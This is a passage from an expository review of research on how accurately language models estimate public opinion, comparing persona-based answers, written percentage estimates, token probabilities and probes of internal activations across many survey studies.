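The comparison gives the models an advantage, because they were estimating the average while the people were giving their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is in effect a report of a shared norm. That is plausible for fighting at a job interview, where nearly everyone will agree, but less so where people differ. Suppose half the raters give a behaviour 2 and the other half give it 8. The average is 5, and every rater is three points away from it, including one who knows exactly how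 opinion is split. A model that answers 5 is closer to the average than any of them, even if it could not predict the split.

The test therefore measures knowledge of the typical view but not the spread of views, which a population estimate also has to get right. The models also made some large errors. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 for reading in church, where people's ratings averaged 6.4, and 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, where they averaged 7.7. Models from different companies tended to err on the same scenarios, so averaging their estimates would remove only part of the error.

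### Predictions registered before the survey

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested separately how well GPT-4.1 predicted the typical answer and the spread of answers in the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual poll of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. For each of the 1,271 people who took the survey in 2025, they gave the model a demographic profile and the person's answers to 258 questions, then had it answer 22 questions planned for 2026 as that person. They registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, before the new survey began, and 1,161 residents later took part. The predictions are pooled from the answers of simulated individuals, so they are only indirect evidence about population estimates.

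The researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranked the 22 questions by average answer, by variance (how much answers differ), and by the gaps between certain groups. They compared the predicted rankings with the real ones using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. To see how high a correlation they could expect, they repeatedly split the 2026 respondents into two random halves and compared the halves.

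| Ranking of the 22 questions by | GPT-4.1 and the survey | Two halves of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

GPT-4.1 predicted average answers well, with half of its predictions within 0.06 of the real averages. Its correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two simple statistical forecasts from the 2025 data. The 0.71 is uncertain because it is based on only 22 questions, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90. The predictions as first registered had a correlation of 0.62, but a coding error had discarded some valid simulated answers, and Bafna and colleagues got 0.71 by recalculating from the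 stored replies.

The variance result is much weaker. Two halves of the sample agree almost perfectly about which questions divide Baltimore's residents, but GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.31, which did not pass the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Its simulated residents also agreed with one another too often. Of these, 85 percent walked a few times a week, compared with 16 percent of real residents, and none rode a bicycle.

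An accurate estimate of the average answer doesn't always show how much people disagree. It does on a yes-or-no question, where the average is the share of people who say yes. On a five-point scale, however, an average in the middle could mean that everyone is lukewarm, or that half the public is strongly in favour and half strongly against. A user asking about a contested issue usually wants to know which is true, and can't tell from the average alone.

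Despite the low correlation, GPT-4.1 could have had information about how opinion was spread and lost it by playing one resident at a time, giving each the likeliest answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found a difference of this kind between the two methods when it tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions. The standard deviation was on average 0.042 higher than in the survey when the model wrote out percentages, and 0.423 lower when it answered as individual people. Repeating the Baltimore test with written-out percentages would show how much of the failure comes from the method.

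The conservative-liberal result is weak evidence against the estimates, because most of the 22 questions concern everyday local matters, such as shops, windows and travel, on which conservatives and liberals in Baltimore barely differ. Even within the real sample, the gaps in one half only loosely matched those in the other.

### What people expect others to contribute

A survey in 125 countries asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their income to help address climate change, and how many others they thought would. Worldwide, 69 percent were willing, but people believed only 43 percent were. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports four models' estimates of the perceived share in each country. The study did not ask the models to estimate the share who were actually willing, so the results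 don't show how accurately they could do that.

In some versions of the prompt, the researchers supplied the true share of willing people. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Country name only | Country name and true share willing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

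Including the true figure in the prompt made two of the models more accurate and the other two less accurate. In the average country, people underestimate one another's willingness by almost 29 points, so a good estimate of the perceived share has to be well below the true share. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave estimates that were too close to the true figure.

When Claude was also given further facts about each country, such as its wealth and average temperature, its error on a held-out set of countries was 4.6 points. Two kinds of statistical regression, trained on the survey's results in the other countries, did about as well, with errors of 4.8 and 4.7 points. Powdthavee and Geiger also report a correlation of 0.77 between Claude's predictions and the survey, but this is harder to interpret because it compares predicted and actual gaps (the true share willing minus the perceived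 share). The prompt contained the true share, so part of each predicted gap was already correct.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people placed the Democratic and Republican parties on political issues. It used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. On health insurance, for instance, respondents placed themselves and then each party on a scale from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance). Six models from 2023 and 2024 also placed the parties.

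Let $R$ and $D$ be the average positions that Republicans and Democrats gave for themselves, and $\hat R$ the position that someone else assigns to Republicans. The amount of exaggeration is the number $\gamma$ in

$$\hat R = R + \gamma\,(R-D)$$

The estimate is exact if $\gamma$ is 0 and overshoots by the whole distance between the parties if $\gamma$ is 1. Human predictors averaged 0.44. The models ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. If Democrats actually averaged 3.5 and Republicans 4.5, the estimate for Republicans would be about 4.9 from human predictors, 5.4 from GPT-4 and 6.2 from GPT-3.5. The values of $\gamma$ varied a good deal by topic, so these examples illustrate the averages, not the typical error on any one question.

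Some of this exaggeration may be reasonable, because the question asked where the party stood, and a party's platform can be further from the centre than its voters are. But that doesn't explain why the models gave more extreme answers than people who answered the same question. Warning a model about stereotypes, or asking it to give reasons, reduced a related measure of exaggeration in most cases.

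Simulated respondents from newer models still overstate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal, Smith reported for Pew in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (September 2026). In a companion piece, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith adds that the errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults. In Baltimore, GPT-4.1 predicted that full-time workers would trust Johns Hopkins University 0.80 standard deviations more than unemployed people would. Bafna and colleagues found a difference of 0.02 among actual respondents, although only 51 unemployed people took part.

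An accurate estimate for the whole population can hide errors about groups within it. Jev was within two points of the true share of Americans who thought men and women were similar at work. But when Wu and Xiao asked it about women who described themselves as having traditional values, it estimated that 20 percent would say "similar", while the survey figure was 62 percent. For men with traditional values, its estimate was 16 percent and the survey figure was 56.

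A model that exaggerates both parties' positions places Republicans too far right and Democrats too far left, whichever side it favours itself, and the two errors can largely cancel out in a national estimate. If the model's own stance affected its estimates, it would instead shift the estimates for both parties towards the model's side.

### Countries with less training text

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared verbalized distributions from eight models with survey responses from 66 countries on 144 World Values Survey questions. They used the same alignment score as in their later study, on which 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt.

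As in the later study, the prompts named no country, so the scores show only which countries' answers resemble the model's default answers. The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1 with the average of all the countries' answers. For most countries, including Myanmar, Egypt and Libya, that average was closer to the survey results than the model's answers were. The model's answers were at least as close for the United States and some other developed countries.

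GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher when Liu and colleagues told them to answer as someone from the country in question. GPT-5's score rose from 0.835 to 0.895 for China and from 0.883 to 0.913 for Germany. DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.817 to 0.863 with the instruction, and to 0.883 when the prompt was also in Chinese. A low score without the instruction is therefore a poor guide to what a model knows about a country.

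The climate study gives better evidence on this point, because its prompts named every country. All four models were less accurate in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet. Both relationships were fairly weak, with internet use explaining 8 to 24 percent of the variation in a model's errors and income per person 11 to 27 percent. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute the lower accuracy to a shortage of training text from such places. This is plausible, although internet use is only a rough proxy for how much text about a country was in a model's training data.

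Thin coverage can also affect estimates for a single city. Bafna and colleagues asked Baltimore residents which of the city's neighbourhoods they knew nothing about. GPT-4.1 predicted that 4 percent would name Homeland, but 56 percent did. The model's training data presumably included text about Homeland, and the model answered as though residents had read it too. Its predictions of average answers were worst for questions about people's own neighbourhoods, such as how many neighbours they know by name.

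### Inference or memory

A model may do well on a familiar question because it has memorized poll results. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested several kinds of simulated respondents for Verasight. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but models that repeat figures from the news would be expected to produce this pattern.

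Models would also be expected to do better on often-polled subjects even if they remembered no polls, because people write about those subjects often, which gives a model more to infer from. Published results don't guarantee accurate estimates, either. Wu and Xiao tested Jev on Pew surveys from 2017 to 2019, which had been public for years. They asked it for the probability that a randomly chosen respondent had given each of two answers. The last column below shows the error from guessing 50 percent every time.

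| Subject | Survey: first answer | Jev | Jev's error | Error of guessing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a retirement account | 56.4% | 69.7% | 13.3 | 6.4 |
| Having medical debt | 30.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Public education in 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Political division in 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Men and women as parents | 33.5% | 57.0% | 23.5 | 16.5 |
| Men and women at work | 63.3% | 61.3% | 1.9 | 13.3 |

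Jev beat the even guess on three of the six questions and did worse on the other three. Its average error was 10.6 points, compared with 13.6 for the guess. These results show that a model can do badly on polls it had every opportunity to learn, but six selected questions, two of them about finances, can't establish how accurate Jev is in general.

The Baltimore study comes closest to ruling out that the model was recalling survey results, since nobody had answered the 2026 survey when GPT-4.1 made its predictions. But ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, and opinion changes little from year to year, so the model could have relied on the earlier results. Bafna and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the other twelve questions. The correlation between predicted and actual average answers rose to 0.80, so the model was inferring the typical answer, at least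 on those questions.

The evidence from the other studies is less clear. Strimling and colleagues modelled their scenarios on an experiment from 1974, so models may have been trained on older ratings of some of the same behaviours. In the climate study, Powdthavee and Geiger swapped the countries' names but kept the facts about them in place, and the errors changed by less than a point. That suggests the models were using the facts in the prompt. When the prompt contained only a country's name, Claude's error was 7.6 points, and its estimates could have come from either general knowledge of the country or some memory of the survey.

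Models are most reliable for average answers and for frequently polled questions in well-documented countries, although a good answer to a frequently polled question may come from memorized results. They are least reliable for religious and political groups, for countries that appear little in their training data, and for the spread of opinion when they answer as individual people. Any effect of a model's own stance should be easier to detect on unfamiliar questions, where it has no memorized poll to draw on, but errors unrelated to stance are also larger there.

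## Describing a population compared with answering as its members

Errors like GPT-4.1's in Baltimore could come from missing information or from answering as one resident at a time. Researchers can find out which by asking the same model the same question about the same group in two ways, once for the percentage of people who would give each answer and once for answers as individual members. If the percentages are close to the survey's but the persona answers are far off, missing knowledge can't explain the error in the persona answers. Because the model is the same in both cases, this comparison gives the most direct evidence that what a model can report about a population may differ from the answers it gives as its members.

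### Percentages, lists and answer letters

Meister and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with five models and three sets of questions. One set had 100 contested questions from Pew surveys, with separate results for Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white Americans. Another, drawn from international surveys, had 100 questions on which countries disagree strongly. For the third, the researchers asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. They wanted a test outside politics and cultural values, which taste in books reflects only indirectly.

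Every prompt named a group, and one version also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. The model estimated the group's answers as percentages, as a list of 30 simulated answers, or through its token probabilities. The table shows the average total variation distance between these estimates and the human answers across both versions of the prompt.

| Model | Percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
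|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

All five models were most accurate when they wrote percentages. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest error with percentages but nearly the highest with lists, so a model's rank on one method does not reliably predict its rank on the other. Some of the error with lists is unavoidable because the sample is so small.

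The token probabilities did worse than the uniform guess, which had an error of 0.363, mainly because they were concentrated on one or two answers. Meister and colleagues also flattened GPT-4's probabilities by whatever amount best fitted the human results, and its error fell from 0.550 to 0.273. This correction requires the human results, so nobody could make it for a new question. But flattening doesn't change the order of the answers, so GPT-4's probabilities must have contained useful information about which answers were more popular. The correction did little to reduce Llama 3 70B's error.

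Crowd workers made the same estimates for the Pew questions and the books after giving their own answers, with an average error of 0.250. Four of the five models had lower errors when writing percentages. GPT-4 had the lowest, at 0.204, while GPT-3.5 was slightly worse than the workers, at 0.259. Meister and colleagues consider the workers a weak baseline, because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other party and guesses from a few people are no substitute for a survey. The workers were not significantly better at estimating the views of groups they belonged to.

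Models also stereotyped Democrats when predicting their interest in books. When the prompt gave only the group's name, models gave simulated Democrats a 13 percent chance of being "very unlikely" to read a particular book, but 33 percent of real Democrats chose that answer. The error was much smaller when the prompt included real answers about similar books.

### Separate answers from simulated individuals

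A list written in one reply differs from 30 separate answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, repeatedly asked GPT-4o for lists of 20 answers and found that the answers came in nearly the same order each time, which would not happen with independent draws. The model seems to compose the list as a whole to get the proportions right, which makes the task similar to writing percentages. Researchers who simulate surveys usually send a separate request for each respondent, so the lists probably understate the gap those researchers face.

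Gong and colleagues took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as a member of the group, giving a reason before each answer. In a separate request, it estimated the percentage of the group that would choose each answer.

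The percentages were closer to the survey than the persona answers in 1,299 of the 1,680 cases (77 percent), as measured by normalized Wasserstein distance. The average advantage was 0.107, which is large given that the percentages were off by only about 0.09. The percentages also estimated the group's average answer better in 73 percent of cases. The persona answers were far too uniform, and in many cases all 20 were identical.

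This uniformity helps when the real group is almost unanimous. If 97 percent of a group supports a policy, twenty identical yes answers give an estimate of 100 percent, which is off by three points, while a cautious estimate of 88 percent is off by nine. Most of the cases in which the persona answers did much better involved nearly unanimous groups.

The errors in the percentages were also easier to predict than those in the persona answers. A statistical model given only the wording of a question and the group explained about half of the variation in the percentages' accuracy on questions it had not seen. For the persona answers, its predictions were worse than assuming the same error every time. A pollster could therefore get some warning of which percentages to distrust.

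Memorized results might explain part of the gap. The survey came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October of that year. A memorized table would help more with estimating percentages than with answering as one respondent. Gong and colleagues think the training data probably didn't include results broken down by group, but they can't rule it out.

### The same comparison on 100 Pew questions

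Jang, Kim and Lee found a larger gap with GPT-4o in July 2026. They used 100 Pew questions with five-point answer scales and 100 personas, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled persona answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the survey results. When GPT-4o was asked once for the percentages, without personas, its estimates had a distance of 0.22.

The personas might have been the wrong mix for some of the questions. To check, the researchers drew new personas for each question from the people who had answered it. The error was 0.48, which was no improvement.

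They also tested 100 pairings of a persona with a question, repeating each pairing 50 times. In 57 pairings, all 50 answers were identical, and in 80, the most common answer came up more than 90 percent of the time. The error of 0.46 shows that the answers were also in the wrong proportions across personas. If those proportions had been right, the lack of variation within each persona would not have made the estimates wrong.

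GPT-4o's percentages were more accurate than its persona answers even on the 25 questions where the percentages were worst, with an average error of 0.34 against 0.49. Three small open models also did better with percentages. Their errors were between 0.24 and 0.29, against 0.44 to 0.53 for their persona answers.

Changing the prompt between personas restores some of the lost variety in their answers. When Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description, GPT-4o's error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B, one of the open models, the distance between the pooled answers and the percentages the model itself had written also fell, from 0.51 to 0.29. The persona answers can therefore reflect some of the information in the written estimate, although little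 of it appears when the prompt is fixed.

Much of the paper uses a different kind of task, in which the prompt states the target distribution. The researchers told GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to write out the distribution, it gave almost exactly the right figures. Its identical answers are good evidence that the model can't vary its choices as instructed, a failure that was worse in post-trained models than in their base models. Only the survey questions test whether the model knows anything about public opinion, because in this task it could copy the figures from the prompt.

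The distinction matters for newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took only the tests with a stated target. Across five of these models and five tasks, separate answers missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, while lists never missed by more than 0.05. The newer models have the same trouble producing varied answers, but the tests don't measure how accurately they would describe a real population.

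### Whether an estimate should follow the model's top answer

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues found that written percentages and token probabilities came about equally close to the most popular answers on the World Values Survey, despite a 37 percent disagreement between the two methods. They scored each method's top answer by how near it was, on the answer scale, to the country's most popular answer, with 1 for an exact match. The percentages scored between 0.77 and 0.81 for the three models, and the token probabilities between 0.75 and 0.81.

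The percentages were better because their spread was closer to that of the human answers. The human answers averaged 0.77 on an entropy scale, while the token probabilities averaged between 0.17 and 0.51, which means the models put most of the probability on very few answers. Either method can be used to find a country's most common answer, but asking for percentages is better for estimating the share of people who gave each answer.

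Liu and colleagues object that a written estimate can score well while its top answer is one the model would never give when told to answer as a member of the group. They therefore combine the two distributions:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{prob}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{pct}}$$

Here $D_{\text{prob}}$ is the set of token probabilities, $D_{\text{pct}}$ is the set of written percentages, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is chosen to keep the mixture close to the written percentages, with a penalty whenever the mixture and the token probabilities have different top answers.

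Suppose a survey finds 45 percent for answer A, 35 for B and 20 for C. A model writes an estimate of 40, 35 and 25, but its token probabilities are 5, 90 and 5. Mixing the two with a weight of $w = 0.2$ on the token probabilities gives 33, 46 and 21. The mixture wrongly puts B first, and its total variation distance from the survey is 0.12, compared with 0.05 for the written estimate.

The average loss of accuracy was smaller in the experiments, which used six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the same three sets of questions as Meister and colleagues. The written percentages had the same top answer as the token probabilities 71.6 percent of the time, and the mixture raised this to 95.6 percent. With the mixture, the total variation distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338.

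The case for the mixture is strongest when a researcher plans to use the model to simulate respondents. If the model writes that most of a group opposes a policy but supports the policy whenever it answers as a member, the written estimate will predict the simulation's results poorly. The mixture's spread was also closer to that of human answers, with an average entropy of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for people and 0.85 for the written percentages. Using the mixture corrected some odd rankings too. For example, Mongolia fell from second to tenth in similarity to OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct's answers.

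For someone who wants to know what the public thinks, the mixture adds error without providing anything useful. Liu and colleagues judge it by subtracting the error from the rate of agreement with the token probabilities. It scores higher on that measure, about 0.62 to 0.43, but only because the measure gives agreement the same weight as accuracy. Their term "behavior distribution" is also narrow, since writing percentages for a user is behavior too.

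If the model's own stance affects its persona answers, forcing a written estimate to follow them would also bring that influence into an estimate that might otherwise be free of it.

### An exception among models trained on behavioural data

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on much newer models. Its tasks are economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, and items from a personality questionnaire, so they test knowledge of people but not of political opinion. The researchers either pooled predictions for individuals or asked the model to write out the distribution for the whole population. The table shows the Wasserstein distance from the human answers on two of the nine tasks. The games use a scale from 0 to 100, and the questionnaire uses a five-point scale.

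| Model | Games: pooled | Games: written out | Questionnaire: pooled | Questionnaire: written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

The first three are general-purpose models from 2026, and writing out the distribution cut their errors by 45 to 75 percent. But Centaur-70B, which its developers trained further on data from psychology experiments, did better with pooled predictions on all nine tasks. Of the models that Huang and colleagues tested, it ranked second with pooled predictions and last with written distributions.

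The standard deviation of Centaur's pooled predictions was 93 percent of that of human answers, compared with 53 to 70 percent for the leading general-purpose models. Training on many people's individual choices seems to have taught Centaur to vary its answers as people do. The same training may also have made it worse at unfamiliar requests, such as writing out a distribution. If so, its poor written estimates reflect difficulty with the task as well as any lack of knowledge.

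Huang and colleagues report that models trained on behavioural data generally do better with pooled predictions, but the pattern is clear only for Centaur. Socrates-Llama3-8B-DPO, which was trained on social-science surveys, was more accurate on six of the nine tasks when it wrote out the distribution. Two other such models had mixed results.

General-purpose models can also predict individuals' answers well if the prompt includes enough information about each person. In one task, the prompt for each prediction included the person's answers to the other 49 questionnaire items. The pooled predictions of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were then slightly more accurate than the distributions they wrote. A typical persona prompt includes only a few demographic facts, so the model has to guess much more of the person's answer.

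### Near-unanimous personas in 2026 models

Newer models still give overly uniform answers across personas. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-sol answer as 640 Korean personas, each with a demographic profile and a short life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. The researchers also asked the model the same questions without a persona. The table shows the percentage of answers that favoured the first position.

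| Subject | With personas | No persona | Human survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental priorities | 90 | 100 | 68 |
| Environmental enforcement | 43 | 18 | 54 |
| Climate strategy | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Climate technology | 12 | 100 | 51 |
| Work and family | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Education and care | 79 | 100 | 58 |
| Economic support | 11 | 0 | 56 |
| Housing | 98 | 49 | 53 |

The persona answers differed from the survey results by 31 points on average. All or very nearly all of the 640 personas took the same side on work and family, although 39 percent of Koreans who chose between the two positions took the opposite side. The life stories did not improve average accuracy, since personas with only the four demographic facts were off by 30 points.

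The personas also failed to reproduce differences between groups. In 110 comparisons, such as whether older people supported a position more than younger people did, they matched the survey's direction 49 times and reversed it 51 times. Five other models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, had average errors within the same range of 23 to 31 points.

The main test used a temperature of 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer and so encourages uniform responses. But the average error was also 31 points at a temperature of 1. The models ran with reasoning turned off, and some are small, so the strongest systems of December 2026 might do better. The results cover only personas, so GPT-6-sol might still be able to write out the distribution of Koreans' opinions accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in BehaviorBench when it wrote out distributions.

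### Why a persona answer is not a stance

A model that answers as a Republican in these studies is following an instruction to be someone else, so the difference between its persona answers and the percentages it writes isn't simply a difference between its own view and its knowledge. Its answer may be wrong because it has a crude picture of Republicans, because it gives each persona the most likely answer, or because its own preferences affect what it says. The difference alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

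The Korean results show that GPT-6-sol's persona answers can be badly wrong in a direction that its own choices would not predict. Its answers with no persona are the closest thing in that experiment to its own stance, although a forced choice between two positions is a weak measure of one. On climate strategy, the model almost never chose the first position without a persona but chose it for 97 percent of the personas. On climate technology, it always chose the first position without a persona but chose it for 12 percent of the personas. On work and family, however, it gave the same answer every time, with or without a persona.

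General-purpose models usually represent a group's opinions more accurately when they describe the group than when they answer as its members, but a model's own stance can still affect its description. Suppose half the public supports a policy that a model favours. When the model answers as members of the public, it supports the policy 95 percent of the time. When it describes the public, it estimates that 58 percent support the policy. The second figure is far more accurate, but it is still eight points too high, in the direction of the model's own stance.

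Written estimates can also be less accurate for one political side than for the other. Gong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's percentages to calculate each group's average answer, and adjusted for differences between questions. Compared with the error for moderates, the error was larger by 4.6 percent of the answer scale for conservatives and 6.5 percent for very conservative people, but by only 0.8 percent for liberals and 1.3 percent for very liberal people. A left-leaning stance could produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of conservative writing in the training text. The researchers measured the size of these errors, but not whether they made conservatives look more liberal than they are.

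## What a model's internal activations reveal about its knowledge of opinion

A model may hold information about public opinion that never appears in its answers, however a researcher words the request. Researchers look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Each of the model's layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers.

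Nobody can read such a list directly, so researchers train a probe, a much smaller model that predicts something about the text from the numbers. The probe never receives the text itself, as *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out.

### From a survey question to predicted shares

The main study of this kind is by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and covers 22 demographic groups. An online summary of it, Paper Notes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, describes the procedure. The prompt names a group, such as people who live in the South, and then asks a question from a Pew survey. The language model processes the prompt, and the researchers record its activations at one layer as a list $x$. For each possible answer $k$, the probe has its own list of weights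 $\theta_k$. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results to get a score, and turns the scores into shares:

$$Q_k=\frac{e^{\theta_k\cdot x}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j\cdot x}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights until its predicted shares are close to the survey's, but doesn't change the language model. The researchers used 70 percent of the questions for training and 10 percent for choosing settings, then tested the probe on the remaining 20 percent.

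They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where $P_k$ is the survey's share for answer $k$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

It is 0 for a perfect match and rises steeply when an estimate gives almost nothing to an answer that many people chose.

### How large the gap is

Jahanparast and colleagues report that the probes improved on the models' next-token outputs by 52 to 66 percent. According to Paper Notes, these are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other two models differed somewhat:

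| Model | Reduction in KL, two-answer questions | Reduction in KL, three-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 71% |

All three are small models from 2023 and 2024. Probing requires access to a model's internals, which companies don't give for their leading systems.

A 66 percent cut in KL divergence doesn't mean the estimated shares are 66 percent closer to the survey's. Suppose a survey splits 60 to 40 and the model's token probabilities are 95 and 5, a divergence of 0.56. Guessing 50 and 50 cuts the divergence by 96 percent, to 0.02, but uses no knowledge of opinion. A probe could therefore lower the divergence a good deal just by being less extreme than the token probabilities. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, checked for this in Mistral-7B by flattening the token probabilities. For groups defined by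 age and party, the error fell only from 0.300 to 0.298, so overconfidence probably explains little of that model's gap. It may explain more for Vicuna, which is a chat model.

Also, the comparison is with token probabilities, which were much less accurate than written percentages in Meister and colleagues' tests. The gap therefore can't show how much a model knows beyond what it would write if asked for percentages. To find out, researchers would have to compare written percentages with a probe's estimates on the same questions, but small models like these might write inaccurate percentages.

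### Retraining the last step

Probes on the early layers did poorly. Accuracy rose quickly up to about layers 10 to 15 and then stayed level, so the information was still there in the last layer. The only step after that is the unembedding, which turns the final activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The researchers retrained only the unembedding on survey data. Paper Notes reports that Llama's KL divergence fell by 61.8 percent on two-answer questions and 46.4 percent on three-answer questions, close to what the probes had achieved. These reductions were 75 to 78 percent of those from fine-tuning throughout the model. Jahanparast and colleagues conclude that the unembedding causes the discrepancy between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

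The two results are closely related because the unembedding and a probe on the last layer use the same formula. The unembedding scores each token $v$ as $u_v\cdot x$, where $u_v$ is a list of weights for that token and $x$ is taken from the last layer. Retraining the unembedding on survey questions therefore amounts to training a probe and installing it in the model, so it should perform about as well as a probe. The retraining experiment still shows that the model can produce much better shares without any change to its earlier layers.

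The original unembedding wasn't necessarily faulty. Its weights for the letter "B" have to work in every text where a "B" might come next, including exam papers and shopping lists. Ordinary training doesn't require the probability of that letter to equal the share of Southerners who would choose option B.

### Features that respond to a group

To find out where the information comes from, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Paper Notes reports 2,048 features per layer, of which at most 100 could be active at once. The researchers applied the autoencoders to the attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. In layers 10 to 16, many features were active almost only when the prompt named a particular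 group.

A feature that is active whenever the prompt mentions Protestants shows that the model detects the word, but not that it has information about what Protestants think. So the researchers also gave the model prompts about one group and replaced that group's features with another group's. They scored each replacement by how much closer it moved the output to the model's own output for the second group, where 0 means no closer and 1 means identical. The average across 17 pairs of groups was 0.44. Replacing the features for people without a high-school diploma with those for college graduates scored 0.94. Going from Protestants to atheists scored 0.63, but the reverse scored only 0.37.

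These scores are evidence that the features affect the output, but they don't measure accuracy, because the target was the model's output for the second group, not the survey's result. The experiment also left out ideological groups, which matter most for political stance, because too few features responded to them selectively. The model may still take ideology into account. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found no race-related features in a model whose credit decisions changed when the researchers manipulated its internal representation of race. The information about race may have been spread over many features.

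### Whether the probe reads knowledge or learns it

A probe trained on survey results might learn about public opinion from the surveys rather than from the language model's activations. If the activations encode only that a question is about cutting a benefit for the elderly, the probe could still learn from its training questions that most people oppose such cuts, and then correctly predict that they oppose a cut it has never encountered.

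Because the probe was tested on new questions, it can't have succeeded just by memorizing each question's result, but it could still have learned a general rule of this kind. It has enough weights to do so, with 4,096 for each answer, while the two-answer probes had only about 420 training questions. A more complex, non-linear probe did no better, which suggests that the link is simple but doesn't show whether the language model or the probe learned it. A stronger control would train the same probe on the output of an ordinary text encoder, or of a language model with random weights. Paper Notes mentions neither.

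Robbani tested the probe on groups it had not trained on, rather than on new questions. The study used 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. A probe that read a single attention head in Mistral-7B was 21 to 31 percent closer to Pew's results, measured by Wasserstein distance, than the model's token probabilities were.

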